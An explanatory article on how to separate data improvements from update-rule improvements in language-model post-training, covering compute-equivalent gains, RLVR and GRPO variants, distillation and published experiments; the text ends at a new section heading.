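# Separating data improvements from algorithmic improvements in the post-training of language models

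## What does "algorithmic progress" mean when a model improves after pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developers first train it on trillions of tokens of general text, a stage called pretraining, which produces the base model. All later training is called post-training. It uses written example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training turns a model that continues documents into one that answers questions, writes code and works through mathematics, and the gains can be very large.

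People who measure AI progress usually count gains made after pretraining as "algorithmic progress". Often, though, much of the change from one model to the next is in the material used for training, such as harder problems, better-written answers and a grader that is more difficult to fool, rather than in the training procedure. Whether that counts as an algorithmic improvement is partly a matter of definition, but the answer affects forecasts. A rival lab can copy a new training procedure from a paper, but it would still have to produce or obtain a million good worked solutions.

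### One word problem, three stages

Consider a school exercise. A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each. How much money does she earn? She sells 14 + 28 = 42 loaves, so she earns 126 dollars.

A base model given this text may continue with another exercise, because that is what comes next in a workbook. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that pretraining optimizes a model to continue its training text, which is a different task from following a user's instructions.

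Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes that gap by imitation. Each training example pairs a prompt with a written answer, here the baker's problem and a few lines of working that end in 126. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. The trained model then responds to a word problem with a worked solution. OpenAI paid human labellers to write the answers for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, other models wrote nearly all the answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT set contains about 2.3 million reasoning traces, written by two other models.

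The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a verdict on which answer is better. For the baker problem, both answers might reach 126, one in three clear lines and the other after a page of digressions. In the older method, developers first train a reward model to predict the verdicts. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Olmo 3's reasoning version used about 200,000 pairs. Judges prefer the resulting model's answers, but those answers are not necessarily correct more often.

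*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that needs no worked solution. The training data contains the baker's problem, its answer, 126, and a program that compares answers. The model writes, say, eight attempts, known as rollouts, and three of them end in 126. The update makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. After many thousands of such steps, the model reaches correct answers more reliably, sometimes by a route that no demonstrator wrote down.

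If all eight attempts fail, the update has no successful attempt to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training runs that went wrong, describes a search agent with this problem. Its malformed queries made every rollout fail the format check, so the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples got learning started without changing the reward function. The stages therefore depend on each other, and their order is more a convention than a rule. Verma notes that developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answer, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model by going through SFT and reinforcement learning twice.

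Post-training stages affect different benchmarks differently. For the largest Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers, of 30.4 per cent after SFT, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after RLVR. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same three checkpoints scored 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3. The RLVR stage introduced both a new update rule and a set of graded problems, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the final gain on MATH, more than seven points, came from the reinforcement learning algorithm and how much came from the data.

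### Compute as a common currency

Benchmark points are a poor way to compare such jumps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Comparing a five-point gain in chat with a five-point gain in mathematics is even harder.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert every improvement into training compute, the amount of arithmetic a training run performs. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the new method reaches some score with 2 units of compute, and the old method needs 10 units for the same score. The gain is 10 / 2 = 5. In general, one trains with the new method on compute C, notes the score, works out the compute C′ that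 the old method would need to match it, and takes

gain = C′ / C.

When defining C′ for post-training, Davidson and colleagues assume that all the extra compute goes into more training on general text and none into task-specific data. The gain therefore expresses a post-training improvement as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies this to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and estimates how much more pretraining compute the earlier GPT-4o would have needed to match it.

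Effective compute is the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute used. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 25-fold. Their baseline is a hypothetical scale-up of the 2012 models with more compute, more parameters, the extra data needed to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". More data of the same sort therefore counts as scaling. Better data has no obvious place in the scheme, and in practice it counts as algorithmic progress.

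The size of a gain also depends on the scale and the benchmark at which it is measured, so a figure quoted without them means little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C / f(C) matches the old one with compute C. In the toy case f(10) = 5, but f(1,000) may differ. The paper found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than the older LSTM at one target level of prediction error and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one. The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more.

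### Whatever compute does not explain

Researchers rarely have the controlled runs this definition requires. They usually work from a list of released models with dates, scores and compute estimates, and infer algorithmic progress by subtracting the gains they attribute to compute.

Say that each doubling of compute adds 10 points to a score. Over some period the best score rises by 30 points, while compute doubles twice. Thirty points should have taken three doublings and compute supplied two, so the remaining factor of 2 goes down as algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the general form:

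growth of A = (growth of Y) / e − growth of C

Here Y is capability, C is training compute, and e is the percentage by which capability rises when compute rises by one per cent. A, the algorithmic term, is whatever value balances the equation. In the toy case, a new optimizer would account for the missing doubling, but so would cleaner training text, practice problems that happen to resemble the test, or an error in the compute estimate.

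Algorithmic progress resembles the Solow residual in economics, which is the part of economic growth that measured capital and labour don't explain. That residual is often called technology, though it includes much else. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of consultants, analysts and managers working with AI models, draws this parallel and calls algorithmic progress "an economic catch-all". The study's residual even includes users' growing skill with the tools.

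The habit of counting unexplained gains as algorithmic progress is older than language models. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study of chess and Go programs in which Katja Grace attributed to software every gain in playing strength that faster hardware could not explain. Hernandez and Brown themselves studied image classifiers that were all trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, so they could isolate algorithmic gains fairly cleanly. The gains that remained came from architectures and training methods.

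That arrangement no longer holds for language models, because each developer assembles its own text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of pretrained language models. They state explicitly that it cannot separate the effect of better data from that of algorithms that make better use of data, so the savings they measured include both. Epoch AI's own summary of the paper for a wider public defines algorithmic progress as "better model architectures, optimizers, and other algorithmic innovations" and omits the caveat about data quality. Most readers probably know the number from this summary.

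Some researchers separate data from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues count architectures, optimizers, learning-rate schedules and the balance between model size and data quantity as algorithmic. They treat data selection separately and leave it out of their total because they consider the published estimates too uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also separates data from algorithmic efficiency in its model of AI progress. But it defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and better data lowers that compute too. The same improvement can therefore be counted under both, unless researchers hold the data fixed when they measure efficiency, which they can't do with a list of released models.

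The default has its largest effect in post-training, where there may be hardly any compute to subtract. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3 model. Post-training therefore added less than 2% to the compute. Yet labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Subtracting the compute leaves nearly all of this improvement, which includes the contribution of PPO as well as that of the answers and rankings provided by about 40 hired people.

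Later accounts also group data improvements with algorithmic ones. Davidson and colleagues include data enhancements, such as fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned science collection or on explanations written by a larger model, among their "post-training enhancements". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists synthetic data alongside tool use and prompting methods and counts them all toward effective compute. Epoch AI's study of o1 attributes the model's advance to "a major algorithmic innovation", then explains that OpenAI both fine-tuned it on reasoning traces and trained it with reinforcement learning.

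### Why "software progress" is the better name

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, wrote in February 2026 that "algorithmic progress", a term he had used himself, is probably a misnomer. In the piece, published in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, he prefers "software progress", meaning any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. He prefers this term partly to avoid presuming where the gains came from. He also suspects, partly because of an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that better data accounts for most of them. He concedes that the existing estimates capture post-training poorly, because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it.

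The broader term does not solve every problem with effective compute as a measure of progress. One remaining problem is distillation, which trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, an apparent gain of about 33 times. That gain does not mean a lab could train a student with the teacher's full compute and match a model that previously needed 33 times as much, because no teacher of that size exists to learn from. As Ho points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher one possible. The usual accounts also count only the student's training compute and leave out the teacher's.

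The term "software progress" makes it clear that it covers a mixture of improvements, but not what the mixture contains. For post-training, we need to find out how much of a given gain is due to the data and how much is due to the update rule, the procedure that turns data and rewards into changes to the model's weights.

"Algorithmic progress" may not have a single meaning when a model improves after pretraining. For example, a lab's model might solve 60 per cent of a set of word problems. The lab then buys a better-checked collection of training problems and adopts a newer update rule, and its next model solves 75 per cent. The new rule alone would have raised the score to 62 per cent, and the new problems alone would have raised it to 68. These separate gains account for ten of the 15 points. The other five appear only when the lab makes both changes, so the scores alone don't determine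 how to divide them between the algorithm and the data.

There is trouble even before the counting starts. Wang and colleagues show that a single expression covers SFT, preference training and RLVR. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, each training step follows

average over (x, y) from D of [ G(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where x is a prompt, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. D is the source of the prompts and answers. G is a number that sets how hard the step pushes an answer up or down. In SFT the division looks easy: D is a file of written solutions, G is always 1, and one can call the file data and the rest algorithm. In RLVR the model writes the baker's solutions itself, so what D contains depends on the training so far, and G depends on the number 126, which somebody had to supply.

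## Which parts of a post-training pipeline are data and which are algorithm?

The symbols D and G lump together several ingredients that a developer can change one at a time. Written out separately, the result of a post-training run is

score = f(base model, prompts, example answers, feedback, update rule, compute)

Feedback means whatever is used to evaluate an answer. It can be a label, a grading program, a judge model or an RL environment, which consists of a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a grader for the outcome.

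Prompts and example answers are data, the update rule is part of the algorithm, and compute is a separate input that both require. The base model and the feedback are harder to classify.

Researchers normally hold the base model fixed, but the effect of everything else in the pipeline depends on it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, when applied to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, but that it worked on models of 32 billion parameters and more. A base model may also have learned worked reasoning from its pretraining text, in which case researchers would credit reinforcement learning with a gain that came from the data. To rule this out, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B,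 an Alibaba mathematics model released before OpenAI's o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

Feedback is part data and part program, even for the baker's problem, where it consists of the number 126 and a few lines of code. DeepSeek's programming tasks came from competition sites that don't publish their test cases, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests. The researchers used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that known wrong solutions failed. For open-ended requests, they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. They could have replaced any of these graders without changing the update rule, which is a good reason to group graders with data.

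*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same lab, treats feedback as a separate category. It divides every training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, where the algorithm is only the step that turns data and rewards into the number G. The data source includes answers that the model writes during training. The paper compares two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. In the first, the starting model writes all the answers in advance, and in the second, the current model keeps writing new ones as it improves. Both did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. The paper's scheme classes this as an improvement in the data source, even though no new problems were added.

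### What one lab can hand to another

An SFT dataset exists before training starts, so two labs can train on the same text. DeepSeek built one in its R1 project, with about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and used it to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no fixed file of training answers, because the model writes them during the run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions per update and 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 updates, the model wrote more than five million answers. DeepSeek supplied only the questions and the means of checking the answers. A different base model or update rule would have produced different answers to the same questions.

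The rule in this case was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. Leaving aside some terms that keep the updates small, it sets

G = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three of eight attempts at the baker's problem are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt gets a G of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and G is zero for every attempt, so the problem has no effect on the model even though it is still in the dataset.

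If a lab published the five million answers, a second lab could fine-tune its own model on them. But that model would be imitating another model's attempts, which is a different kind of training from making its own.

### Three tests that disagree

Three tests help with the less obvious cases. Under the file test, an improvement is data if one team can send it to another as a file of tasks, answers or graders, and the other team can use it without changing its update rule. The transfer test is whether the improvement also helps a different model. The human-knowledge test is whether somebody had to add knowledge of the subject, such as mathematics or law, that the pipeline did not already contain.

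| Improvement | Can be sent as a file? | Helps another model? | Needs new human knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written answers | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| New problems with checked answers | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Traces from a stronger model | Yes | Often | Little |
| Problems picked to suit one model's ability | Yes | Only a similar model | No |
| A filter built into the update rule | No | Usually | No |
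| A better update rule | No | Usually | No |

The transfer test measures portability, which is a poor way to tell data from algorithms because a good update rule may work on more models than a good dataset does. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples worked well on students from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, but other traces are less portable. In *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of worked mathematics solutions, and its average score across several reasoning and coding tests fell by 9.55 points. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the model to rewrite the solutions in a style closer to the model's own. Fine-tuning on the rewritten set raised the score to 2.80 points above the starting model's. Both sets are data under the file test, but the useful one came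 out of a reinforcement learning run and suits one particular model.

A different weakness of the human-knowledge test is that it can classify tasks and solutions differently within one run. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out. A model trained on tasks that people built can therefore write better solutions than those people could, in which case the tasks needed human knowledge but the solutions didn't.

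The file test is the most useful of the three for experiments because researchers can change either the file or the rule while holding the other fixed. But its result depends on when they apply it, and synthetic traces are the clearest example.

### How a reinforcement learning gain becomes a dataset

After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the improved model write several solutions to each problem in a large set and kept the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions before a second stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not carry over the weights from the first stage, so that stage influenced the final model only through the solutions.

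*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, follows the same pattern. Its developers sampled four attempts per query from a model trained by reinforcement learning, filtered them down to about a million traces, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those. Someone who compared the fresh copy before and after this fine-tuning would credit the whole gain to data, even though the pipeline started with reinforcement learning.

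Even traces that a model wrote may contain human work. R1's first few thousand training examples began as output from R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warns that the vivid first-person reasoning in R1 comes mostly from this deliberate editing.

### Filtering, ordering and grading

Rejection sampling, the method DeepSeek used to collect those solutions, can be described as a change to either the data or the algorithm. A model writes several answers, a grader discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the training step uses the same loss function as ordinary SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same procedure as SFT with each answer weighted by its reward. The two descriptions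 match when the rewards are 1 and 0. With the baker's eight attempts, three of which are correct, one can change the data by deleting the five wrong attempts and training on the other three with G = 1. Or one can change the update rule by keeping all eight and setting G to 1 for the correct ones and 0 for the wrong ones. The wrong attempts contribute nothing either way, so the update points in the same direction, and its size differs only by a factor of 3/8, which the learning rate can absorb.

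*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on a model's correct answers approximates full reinforcement learning. The argument depends on an extra assumption about how the gradients of correct and wrong answers relate. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers and keeps sampling new answers during training, and there is some evidence that this matters.

GRPO automatically ignores prompts that every rollout solves or every rollout fails, because each rollout's advantage is then zero. A developer could get a similar effect by deleting such prompts beforehand. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO's main benefit comes from discarding prompts whose answers are all wrong, and that simple training on correct answers was competitive with GRPO. If the benefit comes mainly from this filtering, much of it looks like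 data selection.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested this idea on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and machine-generated counting problems. From 100 problems of mixed difficulty, Chaudhry picked the 73 that the base model solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that rejection sampling on these 73 problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage. It recovered none of it, scoring 66.9 per cent on a held-out test, compared with 69.6 per cent when trained on all 100. GRPO scored 77.8 per cent on the same 73.

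The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Chaudhry's main version of rejection sampling took all its answers from the base model at the start, whereas Xiong and colleagues, by Chaudhry's account, sampled from the current model. When Chaudhry refreshed the answers in three rounds, rejection sampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO refreshed its answers 300 times. Sampling from the current model therefore probably explains some of the disagreement, but one synthetic task and one small model are too little evidence to tell how much.

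A list of suitable problems therefore differs from a filter inside the update rule. The list is a file of problems suited to the base model that was used to select them, and it goes out of date as the model trains and begins to solve some of them every time. The filter's selection changes at every step. ScaleRL, a published recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning, counts prompt filtering as part of its algorithm, which seems right for a filter that adapts to the model.

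A curriculum, which presents training material in a chosen order, counts as data if the order is fixed and as algorithm if the order responds to the model's progress. Self-play is the extreme case of the latter, since the training process also creates the tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write small programs whose output a second model learned to predict, rewarding the generator for programs just beyond what the second model had mastered. When programs were instead drawn from the same programming language with fixed probabilities, the resulting model improved much more slowly with compute. Both versions had access to the same possible programs, so the adaptive choice made the difference. This was pretraining from scratch, but the same reasoning applies to self-play in post-training.

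A rubric grader combines a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, with a judge model that uses the list to score answers no simple program can check. The rubric is a file, and an expert may have had to write it. Another judge model might apply the same rubric differently, so the rubric alone doesn't determine the feedback. Some rewards need no expertise. For example, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its coding performance. The rubric, the judge and the word count all count as data under the file test, but the human-knowledge test would separate them.

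On-policy distillation is the hardest case to place. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student generates its own answers, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. No file of answers exists in advance, so one lab would have to give another the teacher itself. The teacher acts as a very detailed grader, so it belongs with feedback and is closer to data, while the choice to have the student generate the answers is part of the algorithm. How to account for the resources used to build the teacher is a separate problem.

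### One base model, two training methods

*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, contains a comparison that looks at first like a direct contest between data and algorithm. The researchers took Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. They fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples from the R1 project, with no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

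| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | SFT on the R1 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

One copy of the base model was trained with reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the other was fine-tuned mostly on solutions from a far larger model. The fine-tuned copy scored higher on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. This comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, because the prompts, update rule and compute also differed, and the SFT data included about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning. The larger model also owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning, so the dataset it generated was partly the product of an algorithm.

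Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller dataset in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base model on all the solutions, including the 15 per cent or so with wrong answers. The model scored 61.2 per cent on AIME 2024, up from 16.8. Three public models that other groups had trained from this base with reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3, 41.9 and 50.6.

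This makes it unlikely that the size of DeepSeek's dataset explains its result. It still doesn't separate data from method, because the source of the answers and the training procedure again changed together. A cleaner comparison would be to fine-tune the base model on correct answers from its own reinforcement learning run. If that model did as well as the one trained with reinforcement learning, the rest of the gap would have to come from R1's answers.

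### Byrnes's five categories

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a broader classification in February 2026. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he sorts improvements in language models into five categories:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Byrnes guesses that these have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, not counting the transformer itself.
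- Methods that let a model handle much longer texts. He considers them important but doesn't put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware and training set-ups, which need constant work and always run into a ceiling.
- Data improvements, including expert-written material, distillation, filtering and changes to the order of training.
- Algorithmic changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. RLVR belongs here, along with preference training and the ability to process images.

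Most of post-training falls into the last two categories. R1's reinforcement learning would count as an algorithmic change outside the efficiency figures, and the file of solutions it produced would count as better data. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He is mainly arguing against the claim that training efficiency improves several-fold each year, and he doesn't need an exact line between the two categories for that.

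A commenter on Byrnes's post correctly objects that RLVR can be measured as an efficiency gain, since a small model with it can match a larger model without it. Compute-equivalent gain needs only a score that both methods can reach, and Epoch AI calculated its estimate for o1 this way. Byrnes accepts that better data raises training efficiency because it improves benchmark scores, and the same reasoning applies to RLVR. His case is stronger where the old method could never reach the new score at any realistic scale, because then there is no finite gain to report. He also notes that Epoch AI's yearly figures came from how well models predict text, which RLVR isn't meant to improve.

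The commenter's second objection is that synthetic data comes from better algorithms and should count as algorithmic, as with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used no human games. This is convincing for Go because the rules supply both the tasks and a perfect grader, leaving nothing to call a dataset. Cowsik and colleagues' comparison also supports the idea that an adaptive process can account for much of the gain. The objection is less convincing for language models trained on human-made problems. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers, 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 software bugs with tests, all of which somebody had to write or collect.

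Classifying datasets by their origin would also leave hardly any data improvements, because nearly every modern dataset has passed through some algorithm. Another commenter jokes that FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, was "algorithmically filtered". But once a dataset exists, a lab can train on it without knowing how it was made.

Finally, the commenter argues that the tasks used in RLVR would have been useless before RLVR existed, so one can't say which of the two caused more of the progress. "Useless" is too strong, because developers were already using problems with known answers for rejection sampling, and *DeepSeekMath* did so under the same correctness rule. But the claim is nearly true in Chaudhry's experiment, where the problems helped very little until the update rule changed. The untrained model scored 67.3 per cent, one round of rejection sampling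 left it between 65.9 and 69.6, and GRPO raised it to between 74.3 and 78.8.

RLVR also depends on its tasks. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, names RLVR as one of the few major advances that are algorithmic, but adds that it is "vitally dependent" on its datasets. Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the same problems with random rewards, and the score fell from 67.3 to 47.7. That was a single run, but it shows that a good update rule is of little use without valid feedback. This mutual dependence is not a reason to call the tasks algorithmic or to call RLVR data. The commenter is still right that the two contributions are hard to rank when they work only together.

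### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought divides data improvements into quantity, quality and coverage, a split it credits to Herbie Bradley. Increasing quantity means adding more of the same, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. Improving quality means adding material that teaches the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions or harder environments, or removing poor examples. Expanding coverage means adding skills that the existing data doesn't show. For example, if a dataset contains only finished financial models, a recording of somebody building one in Excel adds coverage.

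The split counts RL environments as data throughout, as the file test does. The split also helps explain why the human-knowledge test gives mixed results. A model can often produce more problems of a familiar type, and a grader can raise quality by discarding wrong answers. Coverage is harder to produce, because if the model never tries the right approach, the filter has no successful attempt to keep.

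Hu and colleagues' 920 solutions seem to have worked largely by adding coverage. After fine-tuning on them, the model often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as it went back over a step or tried another method. These words were rare in the base model and in the versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Blocking them lowered the fine-tuned model's performance only somewhat, so it had probably learned more than a style. Yet R1-Zero, which started from a larger base model of 671 billion parameters, developed the habit from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and began to use "wait" frequently mostly after step 8,000.

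## How much changes when only the algorithm changes?

Researchers isolate the algorithm's contribution by starting several training runs from the same base model, with the same prompts and grader, and changing only the update rule. In reinforcement learning, each model still writes its own answers, but the files stay the same, so any real difference in the results counts as algorithmic under the file test.

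Experiments that change only the algorithm mostly find small differences between closely related methods. The differences are larger when one method is unstable or leaves out something basic, such as learning from failed attempts. However, chance and unequal tuning can produce differences of the same size, so many published comparisons are hard to interpret.

### From PPO to CISPO

Most of the methods in these experiments descend from PPO, and they differ mainly in how far they let one round of training move the model. The model writes a batch of answers, and training then adjusts the weights in several steps, so the later steps use answers from a slightly outdated model. PPO keeps track of this with a ratio for each token:

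ρ = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

PPO multiplies ρ by G, which determines whether the token's probability is pushed up or down, and how strongly. Once ρ has moved far enough in the direction G favours, for example above 1.2 or below 0.8, the token stops contributing to the update. To calculate G, PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn.

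GRPO drops the critic and instead compares the answers within each group. DAPO raises the upper limit on ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. It also weights every token equally, whereas GRPO averages within each answer first, and it uses dynamic sampling to replace prompts on which all attempts earn the same reward. CISPO also caps ρ, but uses the capped value only as a weight, so the cap doesn't remove any token from the gradient.

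Suppose a correct answer contains the word "therefore", which had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. After a few training steps the probability is 0.125, so ρ, the ratio of the new probability to the old, is 1.25. GRPO with a limit of 1.2 has stopped raising the word's probability, while DAPO continues to raise it. At a probability of 0.15, ρ is 1.5 and DAPO has stopped as well. CISPO with a cap of 4 still raises the probability, with a weight of 1.5.

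### Small differences between close relatives

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the three methods on the Countdown game, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number. Lian then tested the results on four general benchmarks (scores in per cent):

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
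|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

DAPO leads PPO by 3.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.7 points on MATH and 0.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Dynamic sampling made each step take more than 25 per cent longer without improving accuracy. The table has one score per method and no measure of variation between runs, so the ranking is weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another.

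Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO to see which ones matter. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the same 1,800 GSM8K problems. With full GRPO, the models averaged 25.6, 37.3 and 20.1 per cent on five English mathematics benchmarks. Without the probability ratio ρ and its clipping limits, they averaged 26.5, 38.3 and 20.2 per cent, so PPO's central device had no measurable benefit in this setting.

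Other parts of the algorithm did matter. When Carrino and colleagues ignored answers that were worse than the group's average, the smallest model ended at 17.0 per cent, below its score of 19.8 before training. When they used the raw reward instead of comparing answers within the group, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 32.8 to 30.9.

*TTVS* (2026) reports equally close results for Qwen3-4B. It compared GRPO, DAPO and a third rule within its own training method, and GRPO and DAPO both scored 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024 (11 of 30 problems). *Part I* (2025), a review subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, tested popular techniques separately in a single code base and concluded that adding two of them to a plain PPO loss was enough.

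*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler recipe still: plain GRPO with a raised upper limit on ρ and the same settings throughout training. It raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on nine mathematics benchmarks from 37.65 to 54.87 per cent. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe with changing settings, had brought the same starting model to 53.08 per cent with about twice the compute. Starting from a stronger model, JustRL reached 64.32 per cent, compared with 63.81 for QuestA, a rival recipe.

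The competing models were trained on different problems, and QuestA also used partial solutions by larger models as hints, so these results don't isolate the effect of the update rule. They do cast doubt on whether the elaborate schedules produced much of the gain. He and colleagues also tried two common refinements. A penalty for very long answers lowered the AIME 2024 score from 55 to 50 per cent. Adding a more lenient answer checker, which is a change to the grader, lowered it further to 45 per cent.

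Methods that have less in common can differ more. Chaudhry's GRPO runs beat rejection sampling by 8.4 to 10.9 points, depending on the set of prompts, and most of GRPO's gain over the base model came from the hardest third of the test problems. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98 per cent of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved no more. GRPO made the model solve problems more reliably but didn't enable it to solve new ones.

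*MLToolBench* (2026) reports an even larger gap for agents that carry out machine-learning projects. It compares its own method, SPICE, with reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained for 100 updates on 80 tasks. SPICE succeeded on 68.7 per cent of test tasks similar to the training tasks, compared with 47.9 per cent for the outcome-only method, averaged over three runs each. On less familiar tasks, SPICE led by 5.0 points. SPICE also maintains a bank of solutions, which is closer to data than to an update rule and may account for some of its advantage.

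### ScaleRL compares whole learning curves

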